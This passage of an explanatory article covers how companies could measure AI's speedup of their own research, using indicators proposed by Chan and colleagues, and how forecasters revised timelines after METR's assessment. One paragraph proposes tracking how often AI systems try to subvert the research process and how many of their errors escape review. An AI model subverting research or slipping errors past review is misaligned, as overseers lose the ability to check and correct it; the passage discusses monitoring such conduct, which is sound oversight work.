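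### What could companies measure directly?

Loss, capability indexes and time horizons don't directly measure how much AI is changing research. Chan and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organization GovAI, propose that companies also track the research process. The next table matches some of their indicators with the steps that lead from finished tasks to faster progress.

| Step | Indicator | Effort for a company |
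|---|---|---|
| Ability to do the work | Tests on AI R&D tasks | Low |
| Use in practice | How researchers divide their time | Moderate |
| Uplift | Staff surveys about productivity | Low |
| Uplift | Randomized trials comparing people and AI | High |
| Research effort | Number of researchers | Low |
| Research effort | How the company divides its computing power | Low |
| Research effort | Share of spending that goes to capital | Low |

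No single indicator is enough to show that AI is automating research. Capital's share of spending could rise because AI is replacing researchers or because chips have become more expensive. If researchers were also spending less time on coding and experiments, and the company was still publishing results just as quickly, automation would be the more likely explanation.

Chan and colleagues also want to know whether people can still check the work. They propose recording how often AI makes or informs high-stakes decisions, how many errors escape review and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. They would be especially concerned if a company relied on AI for more important decisions while finding more defects in the AI's output.

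Companies may be unwilling to publish such figures, since competitors could learn from them. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. That would avoid some of the redactions that made METR's assessment hard to check. Naam wants more openness and argues that Anthropic should publish as much detail as OpenAI has.

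### How forecasters used the evidence

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's assessment. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The authors now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

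Their main evidence was METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. They published ten days before METR's report on public models, so the forecast did not use the 27-hour time horizon. It depends much more on whether METR is right about the speedup at Anthropic and AI's role in it than on whether agents can do 27-hour tasks.

Other forecasters had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's estimate of about 2 is correct, revising such forecasts substantially makes sense. If the true figure is 1.4 and part of it comes from reinforcement learning, Greenblatt's forecast was close.

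Davidson separates two conclusions people may draw from METR's assessment. The first is that companies will fully automate AI R&D sooner, and he thinks the evidence for this is strong. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until AI far exceeds human abilities, which is usually called an intelligence explosion. Without more computing power, this can happen only if each improvement in AI produces enough extra research to make the next one come faster.

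Davidson thinks METR's results make this feedback loop more likely, mainly because modest gains on capability indexes seem to have produced a lot of extra research labor. But he finds the AI Futures Project too confident. Computing power may limit progress later even if it doesn't now, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs, and more research labor can't replace those runs.
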